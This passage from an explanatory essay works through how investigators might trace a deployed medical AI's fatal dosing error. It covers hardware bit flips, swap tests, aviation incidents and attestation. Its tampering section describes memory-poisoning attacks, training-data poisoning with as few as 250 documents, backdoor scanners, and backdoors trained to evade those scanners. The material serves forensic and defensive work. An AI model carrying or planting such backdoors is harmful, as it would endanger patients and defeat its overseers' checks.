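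OpenAI had similar difficulties with its programming agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found no single large fault and suspected a combination of smaller ones. Apidog's *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?* adds that OpenAI began linking user feedback to particular server groups and hardware types, and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. Sixty switches allow about 10^18 combinations, so two users of the same product could easily have different software.

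At least one fault remained after that investigation. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces it to a security change that first reached users on 1 October 2025. The fault appeared only in public builds, and only when a user's computer had certain environment settings. The program gave no obvious error message. Fitch reported the cause to OpenAI in January 2026.

### Comparing the failed copy with similar copies

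Investigators can narrow down the possible causes by comparing the failed copy with copies that handled similar requests safely. For the overdose, they would look for copies that recommended the same drug for similar patients using a protocol with the same layout. If they compared the failed copy with all the other copies, they might find only that surgical wards use different settings from children's wards.

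Investigators should not match the comparison copies to the failed one on any factor they suspect. If all the copies run the same build, for example, the build cannot show up as a difference.

A single failure will still leave too many suspects. Suppose investigators check 100 traits, each of which 5% of safe copies have. The failed copy will have about five of them by coincidence. If they find two other copies that recommended the same overdose but whose nurses caught it, the chance that all three share a particular trait by coincidence is

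0.05³ = 1 in 8,000

Across 100 traits, the expected number of such coincidences is only 1/80. This assumes that the three copies are otherwise unrelated. If they all run in one old data centre, they may share an outdated build, an old type of server and much else, and we cannot tell from the comparison which of these matters.

Poor records can also make a group of copies look safe. The Ion had the same switch as the Cobalt, but GM's slides list only two airbag failures for the Ion, both unconfirmed, and 23 for the Cobalt and its sister model, the Pontiac G5. GM's engineers looked for an explanation in the cars' design, such as the shape of the steering column cover. But the Ion's crash recorder stopped storing data when the car lost power, so it could not show that the key had turned. Two people had died in 2004 in Ion crashes where the airbags failed. GM left the Ion out of its first recall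 in February 2014 and added it about two weeks later, after criticism in the press.

### Swapping state between copies

A swap test can show which of the suspected differences caused the failure. Investigators swap part of the failed copy's state with the same part of a healthy copy's state, then replay the failed request many times on both copies.

In the earlier example, the overdose needed both an outdated build and a leftover note in memory. If the two together cause it in 20% of runs, investigators should get these results:

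| Copy | Build | Leftover note | Overdoses in 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy, unchanged | Current | No | 0 |
| Healthy, with the note added | Current | Yes | 0 |
| Healthy, with the old build | Old | No | 0 |
| Healthy, with both | Old | Yes | About 20 |
| Failed, unchanged | Old | Yes | About 20 |
| Failed, with the note removed | Old | No | 0 |
| Failed, with the current build | Current | Yes | 0 |
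| Failed, with both replaced | Current | No | 0 |

If investigators only added one thing at a time to the healthy copy, they would clear both suspects. The full set of tests shows that each is necessary and neither is sufficient. The joint effect can be written as

joint effect = p(both) − p(note only) − p(build only) + p(neither)

where p is the overdose rate for each combination. Here it is 0.20 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.20. If the note and the build each added a risk of their own, say 5% and 15%, the rate with both would again be about 20%, but the joint effect would be close to zero.

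If 5% of the 10,000 copies have the old build and 2% have such a note, independently of each other, about ten copies have both. Any of the other 490 or so copies with the old build could become dangerous if a similar note got into its memory, by accident or through an attacker, so updating the build protects all 500.

Investigators can also use the table to check the test itself. The healthy copy with both changes should fail as often as the original failed copy. If it doesn't, they have missed another difference between the copies, such as a cached result or a defective chip.

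Nine suspected differences give 512 (2^9) combinations, so testing each combination 100 times would take 51,200 runs. That may be practical if each run produces only a short answer. For longer tasks, investigators can instead apply delta debugging to the list of differences.

The act of swapping may remove the fault, for example if changing the memory requires restarting the program, which also empties the cache. Investigators can test for this by taking out the failed copy's memory and putting the same memory back. If the overdoses stop, the restart fixed the copy, and the note may not have caused the overdoses. Investigators should save the failed copy's complete state before trying any of this, because the first restart may destroy the evidence.

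## Testing for a hardware fault

If the overdose recurs only on the machine where it first happened, or does not recur at all, the hardware may have produced a wrong number. Engineers call this silent data corruption if the hardware reports no error and the software keeps using the wrong number. Whether investigators can still find the fault depends on its type.

### Faults that last and faults that vanish

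In a single-event upset, one energetic particle flips a bit in a chip without damaging the chip. If the bit belongs to an intermediate result in a calculation, the chip soon overwrites it. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of such errors in training, notes that the next calculation retains nothing of the error. A test on the same machine an hour later will therefore find nothing wrong with the chip.

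If a flipped bit is in one of the stored weights, that weight stays wrong until the server loads the weights again, and every answer until then uses it. Investigators can find the error by comparing the weights in memory with the official file, but only if nobody has restarted the server. Hashing the file on disk is not enough, because the file can be correct while the copy in memory is wrong. An attacker can also flip bits in memory deliberately, and the result looks the same as an accidental fault.

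Chips can also be defective from the factory or become defective with age. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) distinguishes permanent defects from intermittent ones, which cause errors only under certain temperatures, workloads or power supply conditions.

| Fault | Can a later test on the same machine find it? |
| --- | --- |
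| Bit flipped during a calculation | No |
| Bit flipped in the stored weights | Yes, until the server reloads them |
| Worn or defective memory cell | Usually, because the cell is likely to fail again |
| Permanent defect in a processor | Yes, if the test uses the defective part |
| Intermittent defect in a processor | Sometimes, if the test recreates the right conditions and runs for long enough |

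Engineers test a processor by having it repeat calculations whose answers they already know. One test program is unlikely to be enough. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of defects in a graphics chip, in which one typical program could have revealed a defect at only 1,507 of 6,925 possible places. The fatal request is a good addition to the test set because it uses the same parts of the chip as it did on the night of the death.

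Intermittent defects also take time to show up. If a chip makes a silent error once per 50 hours of heavy use on average, the chance of at least one error in a test of t hours is

1 − e^(−t/50)

The chance of detecting the fault is 18% in a ten-hour test and 95% in a 150-hour test. If the test runs on a cool, idle machine, the chance could be close to zero however long the test lasts.

### What error-correcting memory covers

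In a simple version of error-correcting memory, the hardware stores four data bits and three check bits in positions 1 to 7, and chooses the check bits (positions 1, 2 and 4) so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The hardware stores the data 1011 as 0110011. If the bit in position 6 flips, the memory contains 0110001, and the groups that start at positions 2 and 4 now each have an odd number of 1s. The sum 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position of the wrong bit, and the hardware flips it back.

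This version can make a wrong correction when two bits flip. If positions 3 and 5 flip, the same two groups become odd as when position 6 flips alone, so the hardware changes position 6, which was right. The usual design adds another check bit that lets the hardware detect two flips but not repair them, and three or more can still go undetected.

Altenbernd and colleagues list two further gaps, errors during computation and errors on unprotected communication paths. If a processor calculates a wrong score, the memory will store that wrong score without detecting an error. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery*, says that error-correcting memory in aircraft doesn't protect the processor's own registers and cache. Tung and colleagues simulated a chip with protected memory and caches, and defects elsewhere in it still caused about 25,000 cases of silent corruption.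 Investigators should also check that the protection exists, since it is disputed whether the 2005 Camry had any.

### How often it happens

Much of the present concern dates from 2021, when Google and Meta each published a paper on processors in their data centres that gave wrong results without raising an error, a fault called silent corruption. Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that it could affect training every week or two, according to Xia and colleagues. Meta reported six incidents in a 54-day training run, according to Altenbernd and colleagues. Tung and colleagues attribute to it 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in the training of Llama 3, which used up to 16,000 chips.

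If all 16,000 chips ran for the full 54 days, they ran for about 20.7 million chip-hours in total, with one incident per 3.5 million chip-hours. If each of the dosing assistant's 100 million recommendations took two seconds on one such chip, together they took about 56,000 chip-hours, in which we would expect 0.016 incidents. A hardware fault is therefore an unlikely explanation before any testing, though 0.016 is probably too low. Training engineers watch for sudden jumps in a model's error, which can expose a bad chip. A dosing assistant gives each recommendation once and nobody recalculates it, so most of its silent errors would never be recorded.

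### What a flipped bit does to a language model

The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. Many models use 16-bit numbers with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction f:

value = ±(1 + f) × 2^(e − 15)

If the last bit of the fraction flips, 0.5 becomes about 0.5005. If the first bit of the exponent flips, e rises by 16 and 0.5 becomes 32,768. In bfloat16, another common format, the exponent has eight bits, and the same flip turns 0.5 into about 10^38.

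Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, used a tool called LLMFI to flip one random bit per trial in three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. They ran thirteen tasks, including reasoning, mathematics and programming. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks where the model writes out its answer. Every trial included a flip, so most flips did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

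On the multiple-choice tasks, the effect also depended on when the calculation error happened. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi model scored 84.00% without a calculation error, 82.71% when the error happened while it read the question, 79.35% when it happened during the first token of the answer, and 84.00% when it happened later. The first token contained the answer, so later errors made no difference. The dosing assistant's recommendation is similar, because its first token determines whether the dose is 0.5 mg or 5 mg.

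A model processes each token through a series of layers, and errors in the last three or four did the most damage. The researchers explain that later layers can partly correct an error in an earlier one. But the difference between layers was small. On a set of science questions, Phi scored 81.26% to 82.21% with errors in any of its first 29 layers, and 80.16% to 80.39% with errors in the last three. The position of the flipped bit had a much larger effect. Flipping the first exponent bit cut Phi's score on the yes-or-no questions to 62.79%, while no other bit brought it below 80%.

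To test longer answers, the researchers took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most of these steps but fell by up to ten points at two of them. The researchers suggest that such steps produce tokens, such as numbers, that the rest of the reasoning depends on. This is a guess from a few examples, but it is worrying for a model that recommends doses.

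### What a defective chip does

LLMFI's single flips imitate a particle strike fairly well but a defective chip poorly. Tung and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, simulated a data-centre graphics chip down to its logic gates and made one point at a time permanently 0 or 1. Of the roughly 600 million wrong values that resulted, 51% were zeros, 48% were other ordinary numbers, and 1% were infinities or NaN ("not a number"). A program that checks only for infinities and NaN would therefore miss nearly all of the corruption.

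Among wrong values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had only one flipped bit, compared with 72% to 98% in earlier reports on ordinary processors. The bits that most affect a number's size were the least likely to flip. Defects in the chip's control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of one processing unit's output, and the wrong values tended to occur at regular intervals in memory.

These results suggest that a chip with a permanent defect will usually cause other errors besides the one bad recommendation. Investigators should recompute the machine's other answers from the same period and look for repeated errors. If only the fatal answer differs from its recomputed version, a permanent defect is less likely, but a temporary fault is still possible.

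### Whether a flip could produce a fluent, fatal answer

A hardware error sometimes produces gibberish, but a single flipped bit can also change one token and leave everything else intact. Suppose the score of "0" is 20, the score of "5" is 8.5, and all other scores are lower. If the software stores these scores in the 16-bit format, it represents 20 as 1.25 × 2^4, and the first bit of the stored exponent is 1. If that bit flips to 0, the score is divided by 65,536 and becomes about 0.0003, so "5" is now the most likely token. Once the software has added "5" to the context, the model continues with "mg" as it would in any other answer.

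A defective chip that set the score of the token "0" to zero would have the same effect, much like a compiler bug that drops the most likely token. So fluent text doesn't rule out a hardware fault.

A bit flip would still cause this error only by a remarkable coincidence. The model may have 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the flip has to hit the score of one of them at one particular step. A flip in another score would probably do nothing or produce an absurd word. For example, an unrelated token's score would jump from 0.5 to 32,768, and the model would certainly choose that token. A flip deeper in the model changes many scores at once, but it would have to close the gap of 11.5 between the scores of "0" and "5" without raising a stranger token above both.

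Investigators can test for a flipped bit directly if the log contains the model's scores as well as its answer. Suppose the recorded score for "0" is 0.0003, a working copy gives 20, and all the other scores match. A flipped exponent bit would change a single score by a factor of about 65,536 (2^16) like this, while rounding or a different setting are unlikely to. If the log contains only the answer, investigators will see just a wrong digit that they can't reproduce.

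Operators can also catch some errors as they happen. Huang and colleagues had the software produce the first token twice and compare the results, which detected 82% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by about 3%. Another method checks the sums of a matrix multiplication. For example,

1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17

3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

(1 + 3) × 5 + (2 + 4) × 6 = 56 = 17 + 39

If the chip calculates 49 instead of 39, the total no longer matches. The researchers applied this check to about 31% of the multiplication work and prevented 80% to 90% of the loss in accuracy. If the software also logged each mismatch, there would be a record of faults that otherwise leave none.

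### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the preliminary text of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial index of the board's files.

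The flight data pointed to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. According to JetBlue's service report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, mechanics replaced ELAC 2 and the system then passed its test. The test showed that the repaired aircraft worked, but it didn't show what had gone wrong in the old computer. Thales, which made the computers, later examined the aircraft's ELACs in France with NTSB investigators present.

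Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and mechanical parts, and ruled out everything except a single-event upset, according to *Single Event Upset*, a page from Belgium's solar data centre, SIDC. On 28 November Airbus told airlines that ELACs running software version L104 were vulnerable. European and US regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify these computers before the next flight. The problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that fewer than 100 were still waiting for the change by the following Monday.

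The remedy was mostly to go back from L104 to the previous software, L103+. According to AeroMorning, the same ELAC hardware was not affected when it ran earlier software, so replacing the chips would not have addressed the cause. Airbus had introduced L104 to make loss of control less likely.

It is not obvious how new software can make a computer more vulnerable to particles. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, could see how software might protect a computer from the effects of an upset, but not how it might increase them, except by removing earlier protection. Daniels suggests another way, which is that L104 added a function without the usual protection. Aircraft often have several channels that make the same calculation and vote on the result. Suppose each of three channels has a 1 in a million chance of an upset on a given flight. The chance that two fail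 on the same flight is about

3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

If a new function relies on one channel without a vote, the chance of a wrong result is 1 in a million per flight. With 6,000 aircraft making five flights a day, that would mean a wrong result somewhere in the fleet about once every 33 days. Software can also protect against this by keeping three copies of each critical value and restoring any copy that disagrees with the other two. Daniels suspects that L104 lacked both protections for its new function, but calls this a guess because Airbus has not published the details.

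### The dispute over the Sun

The Sun was quiet on the day of the incident, although Airbus blamed "intense solar radiation" in its public statement, reposted in ATC News' *Airbus update on A320 Family precautionary fleet action* (2025), and mentioned solar flares in its alert to airlines. SIDC notes that no burst of solar protons was in progress and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. Visual Approach (2025), an aviation consultancy that says it has no expertise in space weather, also found nothing unusual in the satellite data. It adds that the regulators' directives did not mention radiation, and that no aircraft was known to have pitched down during the strong solar storm of 11 to 13 November, when airlines were still using L104.

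The satellite data is good evidence against a solar flare but not against a particle strike, because cosmic rays reach the atmosphere all the time. The absence of incidents in November, when radiation at flight altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level, is only weak evidence against a particle strike. If upsets normally caused one such incident every 33 days, a 12-hour storm of that strength would cause about 0.15 incidents on average (10 × 0.5/33), so there would be an 86% chance of seeing none.

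Passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales also dispute the radiation account. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers point out that French investigators did not mention radiation and instead referred to a switch between ELACs. The French bureau's notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, says the drop probably occurred during such a switch, but labels this preliminary. The two accounts are compatible, because a particle could have caused the fault that led to the switch, or corrupted data that the second ELAC then used. A fault in the switching software could also have caused the drop without any particle.

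The NTSB's investigation remains open. Its preliminary report of 29 January 2026 calls a concern with the ELAC's software design a possible contributing factor and does not mention a particle strike. *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026), from the European regulator, EASA, also describes a malfunction of the ELAC as a possible contributing factor. The final directive, EASA's *Flight Controls* (2026), took effect on 22 July.

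### How much exclusion can prove

Investigators would expect to find nothing if the cause were a particle strike, or if it were an undiscovered software bug that depends on rare timing. They may be tempted to blame a particle strike when they have run out of other explanations, but the strength of that argument depends on how complete their list of causes was and how well they tested each one.

Suppose that, before any tests, they give a particle strike a probability of 10%, all the other causes on their list 80%, and causes they haven't thought of 10%. If the tests rule out every other listed cause, the strike and the unlisted causes remain equally likely, so the strike's probability rises only to 50%. If the tests would also miss a listed cause 5% of the time, 4 points of the original 80 remain, and the probability of a strike is

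10/(10 + 4 + 10) ≈ 42%

Investigators need evidence that a strike would produce and the other causes would not. They could flip bits in the ELAC's memory on a test bench and see whether any flip reproduces the recorded elevator movement, including its size and timing. A close match would show that a flip could have caused the drop, and would be stronger evidence if few other faults produced the same movement.

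A counter of repaired errors would be even better. Daniels helped write landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of critical data and recorded in permanent memory how often it had found a corrupted one. If such a record also included the time of each repair, the lack of a repair around the time of a failure could be evidence against a hardware fault. The dosing assistant's servers could keep a similar count, though it would show only the errors that the checks had caught.

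### Qantas flight 72 and the weakness behind a random fault

In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. SIDC quotes the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, from December 2011, which attributed the accident to a faulty air data unit combined with a design limitation in the flight control software. The unit, one of three on the aircraft, was sending false spikes in its readings of the angle at which air met the wings. In a very rare situation, the software could respond to as few as two spikes from a single unit, about 1.2 seconds apart, by commanding the aircraft to pitch down.

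Nobody established what had triggered the fault in the air data unit. SIDC reports that the bureau considered a particle strike extremely unlikely, while other accounts say it found too little evidence to decide. The cause mattered less for the rest of the fleet, because other A330s and A340s had software that could respond to the spikes in the same way, whatever had caused them. Airbus redesigned the calculation that handled the angle data.

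The JetBlue case led to the same kind of remedy. If a particle did strike the ELAC, it struck one computer on one aircraft, and there was no reason to expect another strike on that aircraft rather than any other. But every aircraft with L104 had the weakness that let a strike move the elevators, and regulators judged that in the worst case this movement could overload the aircraft's structure. They could therefore order a return to the previous software, which was available at once, before anyone had proved what happened on flight 1230.

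The developer of the dosing assistant should reason the same way if investigators suspect a passing bit flip. Replacing the server would not help, because the new one would be just as exposed to particles. If each copy had a 1 in a million chance per year of recommending a fatal dose because of a flip, the fleet of 10,000 would have a 1 in 100 chance per year. A separate program that compared each dose with the usual range for the drug, and caught 99% of such errors, would reduce this to 1 in 10,000 per year. It would also catch many overdoses with other causes, so the developer could add it without waiting for proof that a particle caused the failure.

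## Testing for tampering

People can deliberately cause hardware faults and most of the other faults that could have led to the overdose. Investigators can start by asking where someone could have made a change, because the location determines how many copies the change affects and what evidence it leaves.

| Where somebody makes the change | Copies affected | What investigators can compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
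| One copy's memory or documents | One | That copy's data with its backups and with other copies |
| Weights or software on one server | Those on that server | The server's files and memory with the official release |
| Central instructions | All, at once | The instructions in use that night with the last approved version |
| The official release | All that install it | The release with a record made when training ended |
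| Training data | All | Only earlier models, because this model never existed without the change |

In the first two cases, the failed copy differs from the others. In the last three, all 10,000 copies match and the overdose recurs on a fresh copy, so the tampering looks like a shared flaw.

Someone can tamper with one copy long before it fails. *Hidden in Memory* describes attacks in which a document or web page causes an assistant to store a false memory, which can remain inactive at first and then affect several later conversations. The log from the time of the failure would then contain the false memory but not its source. Investigators would have to find out when the copy stored the memory and what it was reading at the time.

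### Fingerprints of software and weights

Car inspectors already check for altered software. The engine computer in a modern American car can calculate a calibration verification number from its program and settings. An inspector plugs in a reader to get the number and compares it with the one the manufacturer has registered for that version of the software. Cars with unapproved engine software have failed California's emissions inspections since July 2021.

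The number is four bytes long, so it has about 4.3 billion possible values. An accidental change to the software is very unlikely to leave the number the same, but a determined person might be able to alter the software in a way that does. The engine computer also calculates its own number, so altered software could report the old one.

A matching number shows only that the car has the official software. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution during the test. That software came from the factory, so its number would have matched the manufacturer's.

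Investigators can check the weights for tampering with a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common type, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which gives about 10^77 possible values. Cryptographers know of no practical way to alter a file and keep its SHA-256 hash. The developer can also sign the hash with a private key, so that an attacker who replaces the weights file can't replace the official hash too.

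Hashing the file in pieces shows how much of it has changed. Suppose the dosing model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 GB, and the developer hashes it in 1,400 pieces of 100 MB. If only one piece differs on the failed copy's server, somebody or something changed a small part of the file. If nearly all the pieces differ, the server probably has another version of the model, or somebody has trained it further. Neither result proves tampering, because an outdated or damaged file would also fail the check.

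### What was in memory that night

Suppose the server loaded the weights on Tuesday, the patient died on Thursday, and investigators hashed the file on Friday. A correct hash shows only that the file was intact on Friday. Somebody could have changed the weights in memory without changing the file, or replaced the file and restored the original before Friday.

Until somebody restarts the server, investigators can check the weights in its memory, as they would for a flipped bit. They have to load the official file the same way on a similar server and compare the two sets of numbers. They can't simply compare hashes, because serving software often compresses the weights as it loads them and divides them among several chips.

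A restart erases the direct evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider recovering data from an AI chip's memory largely aspirational unless the operator prepared for it before the incident. Investigators can still check the copy's other answers from that week against their random seeds. This should reveal heavily altered weights, but it might miss a change that affects only one rare kind of request.

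### How attestation works

Attestation is signed evidence from a machine of which software and weights it was running at a given time. In a typical design it works as follows:

1. The chip maker builds a private key into each chip and certifies the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. As the server starts, it hashes each program before running it and adds the hash to a protected register.
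3. The program that loads the model hashes the weights and adds that hash too.
4. A checker sends the server a new random number.
5. The chip signs the register's value together with the random number.
6. The checker verifies the signature and compares the value with the one that the approved software and weights should produce.

The random number prevents the server from reusing an old report. The register prevents a program from erasing its own entry, because the hardware allows only one way to update it:

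new value = H(old value followed by new hash)

Here H is the hash function. A program that starts later can add entries, but it cannot restore an earlier value or choose the final one.

Current server processors from Intel and AMD can produce signed reports of this kind for a protected virtual machine. Nvidia's data-centre chips, starting with the H100, can produce them for their own firmware and settings. The reports don't automatically include the model's weights. To include them, the operator has to write loading software that hashes the weights and adds the result to the report.

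Even then, the report shows only what the server loaded, and the weights can change afterwards. The hardware encrypts or isolates the protected memory to keep outsiders from changing it, but a bug in the approved software could still let someone do so. The scheme also depends on the chip's key staying secret, and in 2025 academic researchers extracted such keys from servers they had physical access to. An operator who owns the server has that access, which matters if the operator is a suspect.

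An attestation report made on Friday can't show what was running on Thursday. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, settings, retrieved documents and serving software that produced it. To provide that link for the overdose, the server would have had to sign, that night, a hash of the request and the answer along with its software and weights.

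### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users on X asked about unrelated topics, including baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. The change that caused this was made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Nearly two days later, xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification", which had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". According to IT-Online, the company found the change in the instructions for the bot that replies to users on X, and admitted that somebody had circumvented its review process.

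xAI published little evidence for this account. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* reports that the company did not identify the employee. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* adds that xAI gave no technical details of what had changed or how the change had passed review.

Outsiders could confirm the behaviour. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received an answer about white genocide. She noticed that Grok kept making nearly identical points, although chatbot answers normally vary, and concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response. Similar replies to so many different questions are good evidence of a central cause, because a peculiar input or one faulty server would not explain them.

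It is weaker evidence of what that cause was. The investor Paul Graham thought Grok's replies looked like a bug from a recent update, and an instruction that somebody inserted by mistake could produce the same replies as one inserted on purpose. Outsiders could not check who made the change or when. The replies also soon disappeared from X, so later investigators would need copies that users had saved.

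After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was still publishing them regularly in November 2025, while Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models. But published instructions may not be the ones in use. In July 2025, xAI blamed antisemitic posts by Grok on instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line never appeared in the published history, which xAI updated by hand.

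A change like this could mislead investigators of the overdose. Suppose someone altered the assistant's central instructions before the death and the company restored them the next morning. If the log contains the hospital's request but not the instructions, investigators will replay the request with the restored instructions and get the correct dose. They may then blame the failed copy, although every copy was dangerous that night.

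### How few documents can poison a model

An attacker can also tamper with a model before training, by planting documents where a developer will collect training data. These documents can give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Researchers had often assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be a huge amount for a large model.

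*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

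The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mostly determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a commercial model recommend fatal doses. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during the main training survive later safety training. In one experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

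The result means investigators can't rely on a random sample of the training data. If all the documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's data would contain about 155 million of them. An auditor who read 100,000 at random would have only a 15% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. But after a death, investigators have the request that led to it. Once they have isolated the trigger phrase in that request, they can search all the training data for it.

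### Searching a model for a planted trigger

If investigators lack the exact request, or want to check the rest of the fleet for other backdoors, they have to search the model itself. In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for this in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They found that models with a backdoor tend to memorize the examples that planted it, so the scanner has the model generate text under 510 sampling settings and looks for recurring phrases. It then puts each phrase in front of ordinary questions and measures whether the model largely ignores the question, assigns unusually high probability to its answer, and departs from its normal reply.

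Two other methods study the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the changes made by fine-tuning act on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes some tokens more than others, so the method compares each token's measurement s with its average m and standard deviation d in several clean models:

score = (s − m)/d

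The token with the highest score is the suspected trigger, or part of it. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights*, Bulut (2026) uses a script to list the words that a change in a model's weights affects most. A language model reads this list and a description of what the update was supposed to do, then flags anything outside that description that could affect security. The backdoor planted in the tested model made it write code that sent web requests to the wrong address.

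| Method | Models with a backdoor found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, backdoors with a fixed response | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar, ordinary backdoors | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Bulut, fully fine-tuned models | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 13 tests, the true rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Bulut's false-alarm rate of 2.2% is more reliable, but the probability that a flagged update was tampered with still depends on how likely tampering was before the test. If one update in 1,000 has a backdoor, only about 4% of flagged updates will have one. If other evidence has raised the probability to 10%, a flag raises it to about 81%.

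These figures apply to backdoors like the ones tested. Microsoft's scanner found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says it works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the assumption about memorized examples on a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. This test was simpler than the full scanner, but it suggests that some backdoors leak very little.

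Bulut's method found none of 48 backdoors in add-on weights. Running the original and updated models on six example tasks and comparing their likely next words found 41 of those 48, and 46 of the 47 in the table. Investigators who can run the model should therefore not rely on the weights alone.

A skilled attacker who knows the test can also evade it. When Khilar trained backdoored models to keep their scores low, the method recovered none of the triggers and the backdoors worked as well as before. Khilar also cites proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A clean scan therefore lowers the probability of tampering but doesn't rule it out.

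Investigators are better off if they have the fatal request. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features of the models' internal calculations distinguished inputs with the trigger from other inputs almost perfectly. Suppressing some of these features stopped the switch, but others only detected the trigger. Finding a feature that responds to the phrase therefore isn't enough to explain the overdose.

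The trigger can also help distinguish a planted backdoor from an ordinary flaw. If two meaningless words in a patient's record produce a tenfold overdose for any drug, a planted backdoor is a plausible explanation. An ordinary flaw is more likely to involve something that could make a model misread a dose, such as a missing zero. Part of a planted trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

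### Malice or accident

A mismatched hash or a backdoor shows that something changed the model, but investigators need evidence about the people involved to establish that anyone meant harm. Microsoft notes that innocent mistakes can produce behaviour like a backdoor's. A developer might collect poisoned data without knowing it, or train on hundreds of copies of one badly scanned protocol.

Investigators can start with records of who had access to the altered file and who used that access. A name in a log identifies only an account, which somebody else may have been using, and the log is useful only if the person who made the change could not also edit it. What the person did before and after the change also matters, because somebody who bypassed review, disguised the change and restored the original after the death is harder to excuse than somebody who made a mistake in an approved update.

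Bypassing review does not prove malice. In February 2025, three months before the South Africa incident, Grok's instructions included an order to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. A co-founder of xAI said that an employee had made this change without asking anyone, and Willison reproduces his explanation that the employee thought it would help. VentureBeat could not tell whether the May change was motivated by politics or a personal grievance, or was a failed experiment.

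The timing of a change is good evidence only if changes are rare. If a company changes its servers' settings 24 times a day on average, there is a 63% chance of at least one change in the hour before any given death. If it changes them once a month, the chance is about 0.14%, and a change in that hour deserves close attention. Investigators should also check whether the suspect could have known when the altered model would treat a patient.

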